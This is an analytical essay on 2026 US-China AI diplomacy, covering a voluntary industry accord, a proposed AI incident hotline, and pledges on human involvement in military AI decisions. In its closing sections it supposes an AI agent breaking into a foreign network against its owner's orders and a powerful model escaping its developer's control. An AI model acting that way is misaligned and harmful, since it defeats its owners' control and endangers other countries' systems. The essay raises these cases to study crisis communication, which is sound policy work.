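On 29 September the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

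Signing required very little of the companies, and all six did it, so the signatures don't distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. The Accord also didn't limit how fast the companies could develop AI. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Outsiders could learn more from the Accord if the evaluators publish their findings, or if one company refuses an audit that the others accept. It offers Beijing little reassurance, since no Chinese company signed it and it doesn't restrict the American government.

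### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Washington and Beijing held a first discussion of AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit that followed, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

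The two governments described the agreement in different words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. The difference is probably harmless in a communiqué, but in an emergency, a Chinese officer who received a message about a "super intelligence incident" might conclude that an American company had lost control of something far more powerful than a faulty chatbot.

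Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss") says the two sides had to agree in the November talks on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. They also had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 17 November public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

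It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. The caption accompanied an essay by Gilad Abiri (2026), who wanted the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a system.

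The leaders' own results were modest. Trump said they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but in another he mentioned only major military operations. Even the narrower version would go further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered the decision to use nuclear weapons.

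Verifying such a promise would be very difficult. An observer who sees a missile launch can't tell whether an officer chose the target or spent two seconds approving a computer's choice. Checking would mean examining the command systems that both armed forces most need to protect, so the trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe here.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent defended the limits in the same interview and said American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could believe that the United States wanted to avoid an accident and still conclude that it meant to keep China behind.

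### What a hotline can calm

The comparison with the Cold War hotline is useful because the hotline had a limited purpose. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the next year. In the 1967 Middle East war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged ship, the USS *Liberty*. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not their purpose, and the message gave them an innocent explanation before they had to guess.

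An AI channel could do the same when an agent breaks into a foreign network against its owner's orders, or when each government suspects the other of an attack by a third party. The message must contain something a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to send. Suppose Alder's government discovers an intrusion from Birch's country and thinks there is a 30% chance it was deliberate. Birch's government would have a 90% chance of calling to explain after a real accident, and a 60% chance of calling to lie after a deliberate attack, so a call lowers Alder's estimate only to about 22%. But if Birch's government calls before Alder has noticed anything, and tells Alder's engineers how to shut the agent out, the estimate falls to about 5%, assuming there is only a 10% chance that a deliberate attacker would make such a call.

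A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. If officials agreed beforehand which events require a call, they would have less room to treat answering as a political favour.

A hotline can't reassure a government that fears what its rival will be able to do next year. Messages from Washington can't show that there is no secret project, or bind a later president who has gained a decisive strategic advantage. An honest alert might increase the fear. If American officials report that a powerful model has escaped, they reveal how capable it is and how poorly its developer controlled it, and a Chinese planner who was already considering sabotage may see a reason to act. Governments would therefore be tempted to report late or omit details.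 They could reduce that temptation by limiting an alert to what the other side needs to protect itself, such as which systems are in danger and how to block the escaped model, without explaining how the model works.
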